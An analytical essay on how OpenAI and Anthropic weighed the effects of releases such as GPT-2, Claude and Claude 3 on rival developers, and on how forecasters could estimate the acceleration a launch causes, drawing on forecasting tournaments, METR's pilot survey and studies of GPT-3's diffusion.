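OpenAI had already held back one model, GPT-2, partly because of what other developers might do. Anthropic kept an early version of Claude from the public in 2022 and later said that it had wanted to avoid starting a race. In 2024, critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities when it released Claude 3. Neither company seems to have recruited forecasters for these decisions. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own explanations, some of them given years later.

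### GPT-2 and the groups that could copy it

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only a much smaller version for researchers. It withheld the full model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy), the training data and the training code. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI explained that people could use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others or produce spam and abuse in bulk.

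These reasons all concern misuse. OpenAI did consider other developers, but only as groups that might build their own GPT-2 and publish it. It acknowledged that some researchers could already do this, but argued that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and give the field more time to discuss the consequences.

OpenAI didn't discuss whether announcing GPT-2 would lead other developers to move faster, though the announcement contained information they could use. It described the model as a direct scale-up of its predecessor, with more than ten times the parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and more than ten times the training data. OpenAI also published a technical paper and a table of record scores. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to, GPT-2 scored 70.7 percent, up from the previous record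 of 63.7 percent. Anyone reading this could conclude that a larger model was worth paying for. By August, according to a timeline that OpenAI published, researchers at the chip company Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. They might have done so without the announcement, but OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2's weights gave them no reason to wait.

OpenAI also seems to have thought differently about the speed of AI progress in 2019 than it did later. It said then that controlling research in this area would slow AI progress as a whole, and apparently meant this as a drawback. Four years later, it asked forecasters how to avoid speeding up that progress.

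Over the following months OpenAI used what it called "staged release", publishing larger versions of GPT-2 one at a time and studying the effects of each before moving to the next. In May 2019 it released a version with 345 million parameters; the full model had 1.5 billion. The factors it listed for the decision included how easily people could produce coherent text with each version and how soon others were likely to replicate and publish one. It judged that many groups could already train a model as capable as the 345-million version. It attached no probabilities or dates to these factors, so the decision rested on informed judgment, with advice from outside experts.

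By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet published a full-size copy. Hugging Face, a company that builds open-source AI software, had adopted a similar staged approach, as had a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. AI21 Labs, a startup, had released only a small version of its own text generator. OpenAI concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible". It said its staff often didn't know whom to contact at another organization, and the conversations required people to talk candidly about systems they considered proprietary.

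This is decent evidence that one developer's caution can spread, the reverse of the bad norms OpenAI worried about in 2023. But a single group could end the arrangement. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues described building a full-size copy of GPT-2 at Brown University and putting its weights online while OpenAI was still withholding the original. They pointed out that delaying a release for security works only if the model is hard to replicate.

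OpenAI released the full model in November 2019. It acknowledged that other developers had released larger language models since August, but it kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release to learn from. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey by its partners at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the previous version, so releasing the full model seemed to add little danger.

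OpenAI was more open about GPT-2 than it later was about GPT-4. It published its reasons on the day it announced the model, admitted it wasn't sure the decision was right, and updated its account three times in nine months. The groups it dealt with were easier to persuade than today's competitors would be, since most of them published research and probably had little revenue to lose by waiting.

### The version of Claude that stayed in the laboratory

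Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and launched it in March 2023. It explained the wait in two sentences of *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a long strategy statement it published six days before OpenAI launched GPT-4. It said that it had prioritized safety research over public deployment, and that it had begun deploying Claude now that the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller.

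Those sentences appear in a passage where Anthropic wrote that it generally didn't publish research that makes AI more capable, because it didn't want to speed up that progress. It also tried to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities", even when it published nothing about how it had achieved them, so it had the demonstration effect in mind. Elsewhere in the post it warned that rapid progress could set off races between companies or countries, but it didn't give this as its reason for holding back Claude.

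Anthropic also argued that it had to keep building powerful models. Some safety problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models, so researchers who stay far behind the frontier may learn much less. A developer could do this research without showing rivals what is possible by training a powerful model and not releasing it. But this is hard to sustain because, as one reader of the post pointed out, large models are very expensive to train, and releases and deals with big technology companies help pay for them.

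Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcast host Nikhil Kamath in February 2026 that the company had delayed releasing Claude because it feared the release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely, according to NDTV. Once OpenAI had launched its own chatbot, the race had begun and Anthropic felt free to release Claude. Amodei thought the delay had probably gained the world "a few months". He also said it had been very expensive and had probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI.

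In both accounts Anthropic waited for another company to move, but the reasons for ending the wait differ. Anthropic said in 2023 that the gap in capability had narrowed, while Amodei said in 2026 that the race had already started. Those reasons would have led to different decisions if ChatGPT had been a sensation in November 2022 while Claude was still far better than anything on the market. Anthropic could have launched the next day under the 2026 reasoning, but should have kept waiting under the 2023 reasoning because a launch would have shown rivals something new. The 2023 post also contains no estimate of the time gained and nothing about lost business.

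Amodei was already worried about racing in 2023, when he said in a podcast interview that Anthropic hadn't caused the "big acceleration" of the preceding months, and that Google's reaction might be ten times more important than anything else. The drawbacks and benefits appear only in his later account, which he gave after seeing how the market developed.

Amodei's estimate of a few months is plausible but could easily be too high. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so Anthropic delayed the race by at most the time between when Claude would otherwise have come out and that date. If Claude could have launched in July, the delay was about four months. But OpenAI spent about seven months preparing GPT-4 for launch after training it. If Claude had needed as long, it would have come out at about the same time as ChatGPT, and holding it back would have caused almost no delay. The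 estimate also assumes that a chatbot from a small, little-known company would have caused as much excitement as ChatGPT did.

Anthropic did not describe any method for judging how a launch would affect other developers. In *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the 2023 post, Matuschak complained that the post did not discuss this subject. He also found nothing about the incentives that would push the company's founders, funders and employees to move faster.

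### Whether Anthropic's restraint was a costly signal

The most favorable reading of Anthropic's decision came from Helen Toner and her co-authors in *Decoding Intentions*, a paper that CSET published in October 2023. CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. The paper concerns how governments and companies can convince others of their intentions in AI when anyone can make reassuring statements. Its recommendation is to use costly signals, which are statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it doesn't follow through. Toner and her co-authors distinguished four kinds:

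- Tying hands means making a public commitment, such as a promise to test models, that would be embarrassing to break.
- Sunk costs are built in from the start, as when a company pays for large testing facilities.
- Installment costs fall due later, as with a commitment to keep accounting for how data centers use their AI chips.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender may earn them back, for instance by investing in models that are easier to interpret.

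This kind of signal is credible because a company that didn't mean it would be unwilling to accept the loss that comes with sending it. Toner and her co-authors applied the idea to the GPT-4 system card and the withheld version of Claude.

Toner and her co-authors thought researchers had received the system card well, but that it had done less to convince people of OpenAI's commitment to safety because ChatGPT had overshadowed it. After ChatGPT came out, competitors tried to speed up or bypass their internal safety and ethics reviews. Google created a fast-track "green lane" for releasing products. Toner and her co-authors believed that Anthropic, by waiting until another company had released a similar product, had shown it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have caused. They classed the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost.

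The criticism of ChatGPT's release was probably right, since a fast track around safety review is a clear example of acceleration risk. A document about GPT-4's tests, published four months after ChatGPT, could hardly undo that effect.

The argument about Claude is weaker. Anthropic seems to have made no public announcement in 2022 that it was holding a model back, so its restraint couldn't serve as a signal to reassure competitors who were deciding whether to hurry. It explained its decision in March 2023, when they were already hurrying.

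The delay also doesn't clearly distinguish Anthropic from companies that cared less about safety. Google also had language models and hadn't rushed them to market, presumably for its own reasons. Nobody knew in mid-2022 how valuable a popular chatbot would be. Even OpenAI later presented ChatGPT as a modest "research preview". Anthropic may have given up far more than it expected to, and only the loss it expected is good evidence of its intentions.

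Anthropic may also have recovered some of the cost of the delay. The story of the withheld model improved its reputation among people who worry about AI, including engineers it wanted to hire. In the paper's terms, the delay therefore looks partly like a reducible cost. The decision could still have been sincere, but a company that mainly wanted to attract such engineers might have done the same.

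### The dispute on OpenAI's board

Toner was on OpenAI's board when the paper criticized the company's most successful launch and praised a rival for waiting. Futurism, citing a New York Times report, wrote that Altman reprimanded her in an email and said the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a data breach. Toner told the board that she had been writing for an academic audience and wished she had phrased things better.

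What happened next is known mainly from Altman's opponents. Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had started lying to other board members to push her out (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's request for comment. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relays a similar claim from the New Yorker, whose unnamed source said that Altman had set directors against each other.

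Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, testified when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in 2026 (Fortune, 2026). According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, McCauley testified that Altman had lied to another director about whether she intended to remove Toner.

The board fired Altman in November 2023, and he was back within five days. The paper contributed to the conflict but was not the sole cause of the firing. Toner said that all four directors who voted to fire Altman had concluded, after years of similar problems, that they couldn't believe what he told them. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser article *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence* described a separate conflict between Altman and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who resented another researcher's promotion to his level.

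Toner's testimony about ChatGPT bears more directly on how OpenAI weighed its rivals. She told the court that the board learned of the launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). If she is right, the directors could not have asked beforehand how competitors might respond. Someone else at OpenAI may have asked, but an objection to a profitable launch would probably have more effect coming from the board.

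### Claude 3 and the promise that Anthropic may not have made

Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024 and advertised it as better than competing models. This surprised people who believed Anthropic had promised not to release a model clearly more capable than anyone else's. They argued about it on online forums where AI safety researchers and some Anthropic employees post.

The critics relied heavily on people who had talked to Amodei. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, had the impression that the company had committed not to "meaningfully advance" the frontier. A writer who had discussed the subject with Amodei in late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, recalled a similar understanding: Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but sell access only to second-best ones, and would wait for another developer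 to release a better model before matching it. Anthropic's earlier launches had fit that description. Claude 2, for example, was substantially weaker than GPT-4.

Amodei had also made similar public statements. In one interview, he said that companies like his shouldn't be "racing ahead" or trying to increase the excitement about giant models. He thought they should do safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". This is compatible with being slightly ahead, but few listeners would have taken it as a plan to lead.

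In a leaked pitch deck, Anthropic predicted that companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" afterwards. Critics asked how Anthropic could tell investors this while telling others that it would avoid a meaningful lead.

The writer who had met Amodei thought the two claims could both be true, because a company can train the best model and decline to sell it, and the threat of releasing it may be enough to discourage new competitors. Others doubted that investors would put in billions of dollars on those terms. The writer replied that a startup could raise very large sums even after telling investors to treat their money as something like a donation, as OpenAI had done.

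Anthropic's employees mostly replied that there had been no commitment. One who joined in 2023 had studied the company's strategy before accepting the job and never thought it ruled out advancing the state of the art. The employee remembered a looser idea, that Anthropic should think carefully about when to release models and advance capabilities only for the sake of safety research. By 2024, the employee said, Anthropic relied mainly on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework adopted in September 2023. At a later social event, other employees said the company had generally tried to stay off the frontier, but never as an explicit policy.

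Participants in the forum discussion disagreed about what staff had believed earlier. One said that another Anthropic employee had confidently described the understanding as widespread in 2022. The employee who had joined in 2023 looked at the private message behind this claim and replied that the participant had misdescribed it. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the message.

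Some defenders of the release argued that Claude 3 hadn't advanced the frontier and that Anthropic had only caught up. Except on GPQA, a test of very difficult science questions, the model did little better than the original GPT-4, which was a year old, and worse than a newer version OpenAI had already released. A critic replied that a company can avoid a meaningful advance and still move slightly ahead while generating a lot of marketing hype.

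The strength of the defense depends on which effect on rivals is considered. Competitors can't have learned much from Claude 3 about what was possible, because GPT-4 had already shown it. But Claude 3 could still take customers from them even if it was only slightly better than their models, and claims of superiority make that more likely. Nobody in the dispute seems to have estimated either effect, and the discussion was almost entirely about whether Anthropic had kept its word.

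The defense also became harder to use within months. *Artificial Guarantees*, a list by the campaign group ControlAI of contradictions between what AI leaders say and do, sets the alleged promise beside Anthropic's announcement of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic claimed the model "raises the industry bar for intelligence" and outperformed its competitors on many tests. ControlAI presents the promise as a flat statement that Anthropic will not work to advance the state of the art, which is stronger than anything the forum critics found in writing.

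The evidence suggests a real intention more than a formal promise. Moskovitz and the writer came away from Amodei with much the same understanding, so wishful thinking is unlikely to fully explain it. One forum participant suggested that Anthropic had meant to stay at the frontier without moving it much, but changed its mind around the time ChatGPT started the race. This would explain why people who talked to Amodei in 2022 remember a different policy from people who joined the company later. It would also mean that Anthropic dropped a policy many of its supporters cared about and didn't tell them.

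## How could a developer forecast the acceleration a release would cause?

A developer could, in principle, estimate how much sooner rivals would launch comparable models because of a release. Nobody tried to do this in the argument over Claude 3, but OpenAI's forecasters made conditional forecasts for GPT-4. Although OpenAI published little about how they did it, the basic procedure is simple enough to reconstruct.

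### The procedure

A developer could take these steps:

1. List the release options. These should include the launch it currently plans and a few realistic alternatives, such as waiting six months, selling only to selected businesses, or leaving comparisons with rivals out of the announcement. If each alternative changes only one feature, the developer can tell which feature matters.
2. Choose indicators that anyone can check later. Examples are the date on which a named rival first sells a model that does as well on a fixed set of tests, the money that rival raises over the next year, and the number of weeks it spends on safety testing before its next launch.
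3. Ask every forecaster to predict every indicator under every option, with a range as well as a best guess.
4. Combine the forecasts for each option, usually by taking the median.
5. Compare the options by subtracting one combined forecast from another.

It helps to include never releasing the model as an option, even though nobody intends to choose it. The date on which a rival would match the model in that case gives the capability lead. Two forecasters who agree about how rivals respond to launches may still disagree about the value of a delay because they disagree about how far behind the rivals are.

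Choosing indicators is probably the hardest part of the preparation. Commercial ones are the easiest to find. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, a standing panel of experts predicted, among other things, technology companies' valuations and hiring. A developer could ask similar questions about one rival under each of two launch plans.

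Safety standards are harder to check, since rivals seldom disclose how long they spent testing, and a company that tested very little can still publish a long system card. The developer could ask forecasters whether the rival will name outside testers, or whether it will publish its safety results on launch day or weeks later. It could also have a few independent reviewers grade the rival's next launch, and ask the forecasters to predict the grade. The grade would be partly subjective, but without something like it the forecasts would cover only speed.

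An indicator can also disappear if it depends on a rival's own labels or reports. In a survey by the website AI Digest, participants estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of persuasion risk from medium to high during 2025. OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework that April, so the question had no answer, as the research organization Epoch AI noted in its review of the results.

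### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer has a finished model at month 0. Its forecasters expect rivals to match the model at month 12 if it launches now, and at month 15 if it waits until month 6. The six-month delay would therefore set rivals back by three months. It would also leave the developer alone in the market for nine months instead of twelve, which gives the developer a commercial reason not to wait, even if everyone else benefits from the delay.

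Such numbers could come from a simple formula. Let *L* be the capability lead in months, and suppose rivals work *k* times as fast once they have seen the model. If the developer waits *d* months before launching, where *d* is at most *L*, rivals match the model at month *d + (L − d)/k*. With a lead of 24 months and a *k* of 2, rivals match it at month 24/2 = 12 after an immediate launch and at month 6 + 18/2 = 15 after a launch at month 6, as in the forecasts above.

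The time gained by waiting is *d(1 − 1/k)*. Once the delay is longer than the lead, rivals reach the same level without any help, and the gain stays at *L(1 − 1/k)* however much longer the developer waits. With the same *k* and the same six-month delay, different leads give these results:

| Capability lead (months) | Rivals match it if it launches now | Rivals match it if it launches at month 6 | Months gained |
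|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Month 12 | Month 15 | 3 |
| 12 | Month 6 | Month 9 | 3 |
| 6 | Month 3 | Month 6 | 3 |
| 4 | Month 2 | Month 4 | 2 |
| 2 | Month 1 | Month 2 | 1 |

A lead of more than six months adds nothing to the benefit of a six-month delay, but it makes longer delays more useful. Waiting a year gains six months if the lead is 24 months, but still only one month if the lead is two months.

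Even that one month is probably an overestimate. A rival two months from launch has most likely finished training and may not be able to move any faster. If it will release an equal model at month 2 regardless, the delay has no effect on it. The delay also does little to slow other developers, because they will learn from the rival's model instead. Developers who were 24 months behind would see that model at month 2 and catch up at month 13 (2 + 22/2), only one month later than if the first developer had launched immediately instead of waiting six months.

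A developer needs a good estimate of its lead over its closest rival before it can say much about the effects of delaying a release. Even a small gain from a delay may be worth having if the rival would otherwise skip a month of testing to launch early, so forecasters should predict testing time separately from launch dates.

### When a delay tells the forecasters something

A forecaster who is asked what will happen if a company delays its model by six months may infer that the company has found a serious flaw. A flawed model is easier to match, so the forecaster predicts that rivals will catch up sooner, which makes the delay seem less useful than it would be for a sound model. This correctly answers the question as worded, but the developer wanted to know the effect of delaying the model it actually has.

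The mistake can also be large in the other direction. In the invented example, suppose the lead is equally likely to be 6 months or 24, and only the developer knows which. Forecasters expect it to launch at once if rivals are close and to wait if they are far behind. They would then predict a match at month 3 if it launches now (6/2) and at month 15 if it waits. Waiting delays the match by three months with either lead, but the two forecasts differ by twelve. The other nine months arise because the forecasters infer from the developer's decision how far behind the rivals are.

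Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, made this point about markets in which people bet on what will happen if somebody takes a certain decision. Dynomight, a pseudonymous blogger, argued that these markets have the same problems as observational studies unless their designers are careful. If the decision goes the other way, the bettors get their money back, so they need to think only about the circumstances in which someone would take it. A later post, *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, gives the general rule. If *A* has a 90 percent probability given *B*, then a person who observes *B* should expect *A*, but that person has learned nothing about the chance of *A* if they bring *B* about themselves. (Futarchy is the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to make decisions with such markets.)

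Hanson replied in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that bets conditional on random decisions solve the problem. If a lottery picks the launch date, traders can't infer anything about the model or its rivals from the date. A board is unlikely to leave a launch worth billions of dollars to a lottery, but it might leave a smaller choice to one, such as whether the announcement includes a table of rivals' scores.

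A developer can more easily keep a hired panel from reading too much into a decision to delay, because it can tell the forecasters what to assume. It might ask them to suppose that the board orders a six-month wait for reasons unrelated to the model's quality or to rivals' progress. It can also let them try the model and read the developer's own estimate of its lead, so they have less to infer from the decision. The question should also specify what rivals know during the wait, since they can learn what is possible from an announcement or from employees who talk about the model, even if the company withholds it for six months.

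### Scoring the option nobody chose

As with GPT-4, the developer can score only the forecasts for the launch date it chooses. Forecasters who know this have less reason to work hard on the forecasts for a delay, and one who wants a particular decision can exaggerate them without being found out.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested a method that rewards forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts. The method needs no outcome, so it can be used for a launch that never happens. If each team expects the others to aim for accuracy, its best strategy is to look for the most accurate answer too, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains.

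To test reciprocal scoring, Karger and his co-authors used questions whose answers could be checked. They randomly assigned some people to reciprocal scoring and others to a conventional scoring rule, which rewards forecasters according to what happens. The two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group.

This is encouraging, but a panel whose members all share a misconception would get a perfect score for agreeing on it. The risk is greater when the panel is small and its members have similar backgrounds, which may well be the case when a developer has to keep an unreleased model secret. Also scoring the forecasts for the chosen option gives some protection.

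### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

A forecaster can predict the acceleration correctly even with both dates wrong. Suppose a rival would reach some capability in month 12 with the release and month 15 without it, but the forecaster underestimates AI progress in general and predicts months 16 and 19. Both dates are four months too late, but the predicted acceleration is still three months. The same is true of any mistake that shifts both forecasts equally, such as not knowing that the rival has bought many chips.

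The difference between the two forecasts is more accurate when their errors are more strongly correlated. If each forecast has a typical error (standard deviation) of *σ* and the errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the typical error of the difference is *σ√(2(1 − ρ))*. With *σ* at four months and *ρ* at 0.9, that is about 1.8 months. If the errors are uncorrelated, it is about 5.7 months, so the difference is less reliable than either forecast. Subtracting reduces the error only when *ρ* is above 0.5. A developer can reduce the error further by subtracting each person's two forecasts before taking the median, since an optimist will probably be optimistic both times.

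Even with highly correlated errors, a predicted gain of three months that could easily be off by 1.8 months is a rough guide. A larger worry is that forecasters may misjudge the effect of the choice itself, and those errors don't cancel at all. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a rare case in which forecasters predicted a difference and later learned the answer. The case concerned biology but had the same structure as a launch decision.

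An organization called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned some to use only the internet and the rest to use AI chatbots as well. Beforehand, 77 forecasters predicted what percentage of each group would complete all three core tasks. Their median forecasts were 12 percent without chatbots and 27 percent with them. In the experiment, 6.6 percent of the group without chatbots and 5.2 percent of the group with them completed all three, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

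The results for different kinds of forecaster show both effects. The virologists' median predictions for the two groups were 30 and 40 percent, both far too high, while the superforecasters' were about 8 and 16 percent. The virologists were much worse at predicting each result, but the gap between their medians was 10 points, only slightly larger than the superforecasters' 8. Most of their extra error was common to both predictions, so it canceled out when one was subtracted from the other. The remaining error came from a belief, shared by the virologists and superforecasters, that chatbots would help. A panel asked about a launch could make the same kind of mistake if everyone on it assumes that rivals react strongly to launches.

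### How accurate have forecasters been about AI?

The largest relevant test is a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that participants badly underestimated AI progress. Across three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the progress that occurred an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance to AI systems reaching gold-medal level at the Olympiad when they did, in July 2025.

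Across all topics, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. OpenAI's decision to recruit people for their forecasting records instead of their knowledge of the industry may therefore matter less than one would expect. Combining forecasts mattered much more. The median forecast was roughly one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a good argument for a larger panel.

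Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The combined forecasts didn't beat the trend rule either. A developer could reasonably use recent trends to estimate when a rival will reach a given level, and use forecasters only to estimate what difference the launch would make, which a trend line can't show.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the tournament ran from June to October 2022, overlapping with OpenAI's preparations to release GPT-4. If OpenAI's forecasters had a similar outlook to the tournament's participants, they probably underestimated how fast rivals would progress. Their dates would then have been too late under every option, but their comparison of the options could still have been sound.

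Forecasters had underestimated AI progress before. The blog Planned Obsolescence describes a 2021 contest in which superforecasters predicted that the best model in June 2022 would solve about 13 percent of the problems in MATH, a set of difficult high-school competition questions. The best model solved 50 percent. Both groups in the 2022 tournament also predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost only $100 million to $180 million, while the blog predicted that a run would pass $1 billion by 2025. Underestimating spending is especially a problem when forecasting the effect of a release, because a release speeds up rivals partly by persuading investors to pay for larger runs.

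More recent forecasts have been better on technical questions. Epoch AI reviewed the predictions that 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, made about the end of 2025 in the AI Digest survey. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. They were also nearly right about a test of machine-learning research. They overestimated progress on one set of programming problems, where the forecast was 88 percent and the result was 80.9, and underestimated it on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 62 percent and the result was 82.

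The survey participants did worse at forecasting revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure in the survey explains part of the gap, but Epoch estimates that a correct one would have raised the forecast only to about $19 billion. Many participants also forecast Cybench scores that were too low, partly because they wrongly expected developers to avoid reporting high scores for fear of scrutiny.

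Acceleration forecasts depend heavily on money and on companies' behavior, so these errors are more worrying than a wrong benchmark forecast. Accurate benchmark forecasts are some reason to trust a panel's estimate of when a rival will be able to build an equal model, but much less reason to trust its estimate of whether the rival will cut its testing to launch sooner.

### A pilot survey with a similar design

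The closest public equivalent to what a developer would need is probably a pilot survey that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute and published in August 2025. The survey was about AI speeding up AI research rather than the effects of a release, but METR collected forecasts with and without a stated condition and reported how much the condition changed them.

To make "faster progress" measurable, METR used effective compute, which counts both the computing power spent on a model and improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. METR asked forecasters for the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as much as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. To decide whether two very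 different models were equally good, forecasters had to imagine a panel of experts judging their economic value. A developer could define "matching" its model in the same way, so that a rival couldn't qualify just by training for the chosen tests.

Without any condition, the 8 experts gave a median probability of 20 percent and the 10 superforecasters gave 8 percent. METR then asked them to assume that evaluations showed AI outperforming human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median barely changed, at 20.5 percent, while the superforecasters' rose to 18 percent, which closed most of the gap between the two groups.

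Another condition, better-than-human scores on a set of day-long research tasks, gave both groups little new information, because many of them already expected AI to reach such scores by 2027. Likewise, if a developer's forecasters think rivals already know that a capability is achievable, their predictions will barely change when they are asked to assume a launch that demonstrates it.

METR acknowledged weaknesses in the pilot. Some participants seemed to interpret the definitions differently, and answers to several questions differed by factors of a thousand or more, which makes the medians of such small groups unreliable. The experts also weren't a representative sample. Only one had a doctorate in computer science, though all had some experience forecasting AI trends.

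METR's conditions were test results, which people observe, whereas a developer chooses its launch date. A developer that copied METR's design would therefore still have to tell its forecasters why it was waiting to launch.

### What happened after GPT-3

Forecasters can start from past releases. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a report by Ben Cottier for Rethink Priorities, traces how other developers came to build models like GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020. Seven months later, DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, had trained a better model called Gopher. The first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3 came 23 months after its publication, from Meta, which gave approved researchers access to its model, OPT-175B.

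Even these dates depend on whether a model is dated by its completion or its announcement. DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020 but didn't publish its paper until December 2021. Someone scoring a forecast from public announcements would have recorded a gap of 19 months instead of seven.

Cottier concluded that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power they needed, but had not realized how useful models like GPT-3 would be or how predictably language models would improve with size. He ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the factors that helped developers but weren't strictly necessary. In a more detailed post, *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022), he observed that excitement surged after early users began posting demonstrations on Twitter, rather than when the paper came out. A forecaster comparing a quiet launch with a limited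 one might infer that access matters more than the announcement.

He also estimated that publishing all the settings used to train a model like GPT-3 saves about 8 percent of the computing cost of replicating it, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1 to 20 percent. By his estimate, the lack of open-source training code delayed EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, by about two months and Meta by about two weeks. Withholding code apparently slows small groups more than large companies.

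Cottier's best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 sped up work on large language models at the leading rivals, DeepMind and Google, by six months, with a 90 percent interval of 1 to 18 months. He began by estimating how early GPT-3 had arrived. The trend in computing power suggested that a model of its size was due 25 months later. The largest models usually run ahead of the trend, and adjusting for this cut the figure to 2 months. A researcher's remark suggested about 12. He weighted these figures at 30, 50 and 20 percent, for an average of 11 months. He then lowered the estimate to six, partly because interest in language models had been growing at the top companies since about 2018.

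If GPT-3 saved DeepMind six months, Gopher took seven months instead of 13, so DeepMind worked about 1.9 times as fast. By the worked example's formula, a six-month delay to GPT-3 would then have held Gopher back by nearly three months. With the ends of Cottier's interval, the range runs from about three weeks to more than four months. This is rough arithmetic, but a developer would probably make a different decision at each end of that range.

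Cottier's study can't establish that GPT-3 caused the later models. DeepMind had begun scaling up its language models before GPT-3 appeared. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on Gopher, told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push", which is good evidence of some effect but not of its size. Replication was also getting cheaper for unrelated reasons. Cottier estimated that the final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for Meta's copy, and better chips accounted for much of the saving. He also couldn't separate the effects of the paper, the publicity and what rivals had heard privately. He warned that he was generalizing from a few cases and that many of his conclusions rested on argument and intuition more than hard evidence.

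He was more confident that Google and DeepMind had been held back by the lack of an insight that one impressive model could supply. Large developers have since learned that lesson, which limits GPT-3's use as a precedent. A forecaster today should probably expect them to learn less from a launch than they did from GPT-3, and to be affected more by losing customers.

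## What do later system cards and release announcements say about rivals?

OpenAI seems to have stopped publishing assessments of acceleration risk soon after GPT-4. Four of its later system cards, published between September 2023 and August 2025, have no section on the subject. Their main text contains no forecasts of how competitors would respond and no comparison of possible launch dates.

The earliest of the four OpenAI cards is the *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), which covers GPT-4's ability to interpret images. The *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) covers a model that can hold spoken conversations. The GPT-4.5 card (2025) covers what was then OpenAI's largest language model, and the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers the model family that followed in August.

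| Card | Date | Effect of the release on rivals | Competitors' models | AI R&D acceleration | Faster science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | September 25, 2023 | Nothing | Not discussed | Nothing | Nothing |
| GPT-4o | August 8, 2024 | Nothing | Scores of two Google medical models | Tests of coding and machine-learning work | Discussed, mostly as a benefit |
| GPT-4.5 | February 27, 2025 | Nothing | A Mistral model that GPT-4.5 had to install in a test | Similar tests | Nothing |
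| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | Nothing | Biology scores of xAI's Grok 4 | More tests, and a review by METR | Only as a danger, in tests on biological weapons |

Searching the cards for words like "race" and "acceleration" would be misleading on its own. In the GPT-4V card, "race" refers to ethnicity, and in the GPT-4o card it also refers to US Senate elections. OpenAI uses acceleration in the GPT-4o card mainly to mean that AI might help scientists with routine tasks or with the difficult thinking that slows progress in a field.

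The four cards all come from OpenAI, so they don't show what Anthropic or Google publishes, and none is from 2026. OpenAI may also have studied the effect on rivals without publishing the results. It sometimes revises its cards as well. In April 2026, for example, it added a section to the GPT-5 card on how well people can monitor the model's reasoning.

### The image feature that waited six months

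OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4's ability to interpret images in March 2023 but didn't make it broadly available until late September. This six-month delay was as long as the one the forecasters had considered for the whole model.

OpenAI's stated reasons for its preparations all concern users. Be My Eyes, which makes tools for blind people, tested a service that described users' photographs, starting with nearly 200 testers and reaching 16,000 by September. OpenAI also gave the feature to more than a thousand other early users over three months and studied how often they asked it to identify people or give medical advice. It trained the model to refuse to identify people in photographs, and in internal tests the model refused more than 98 percent of the time.

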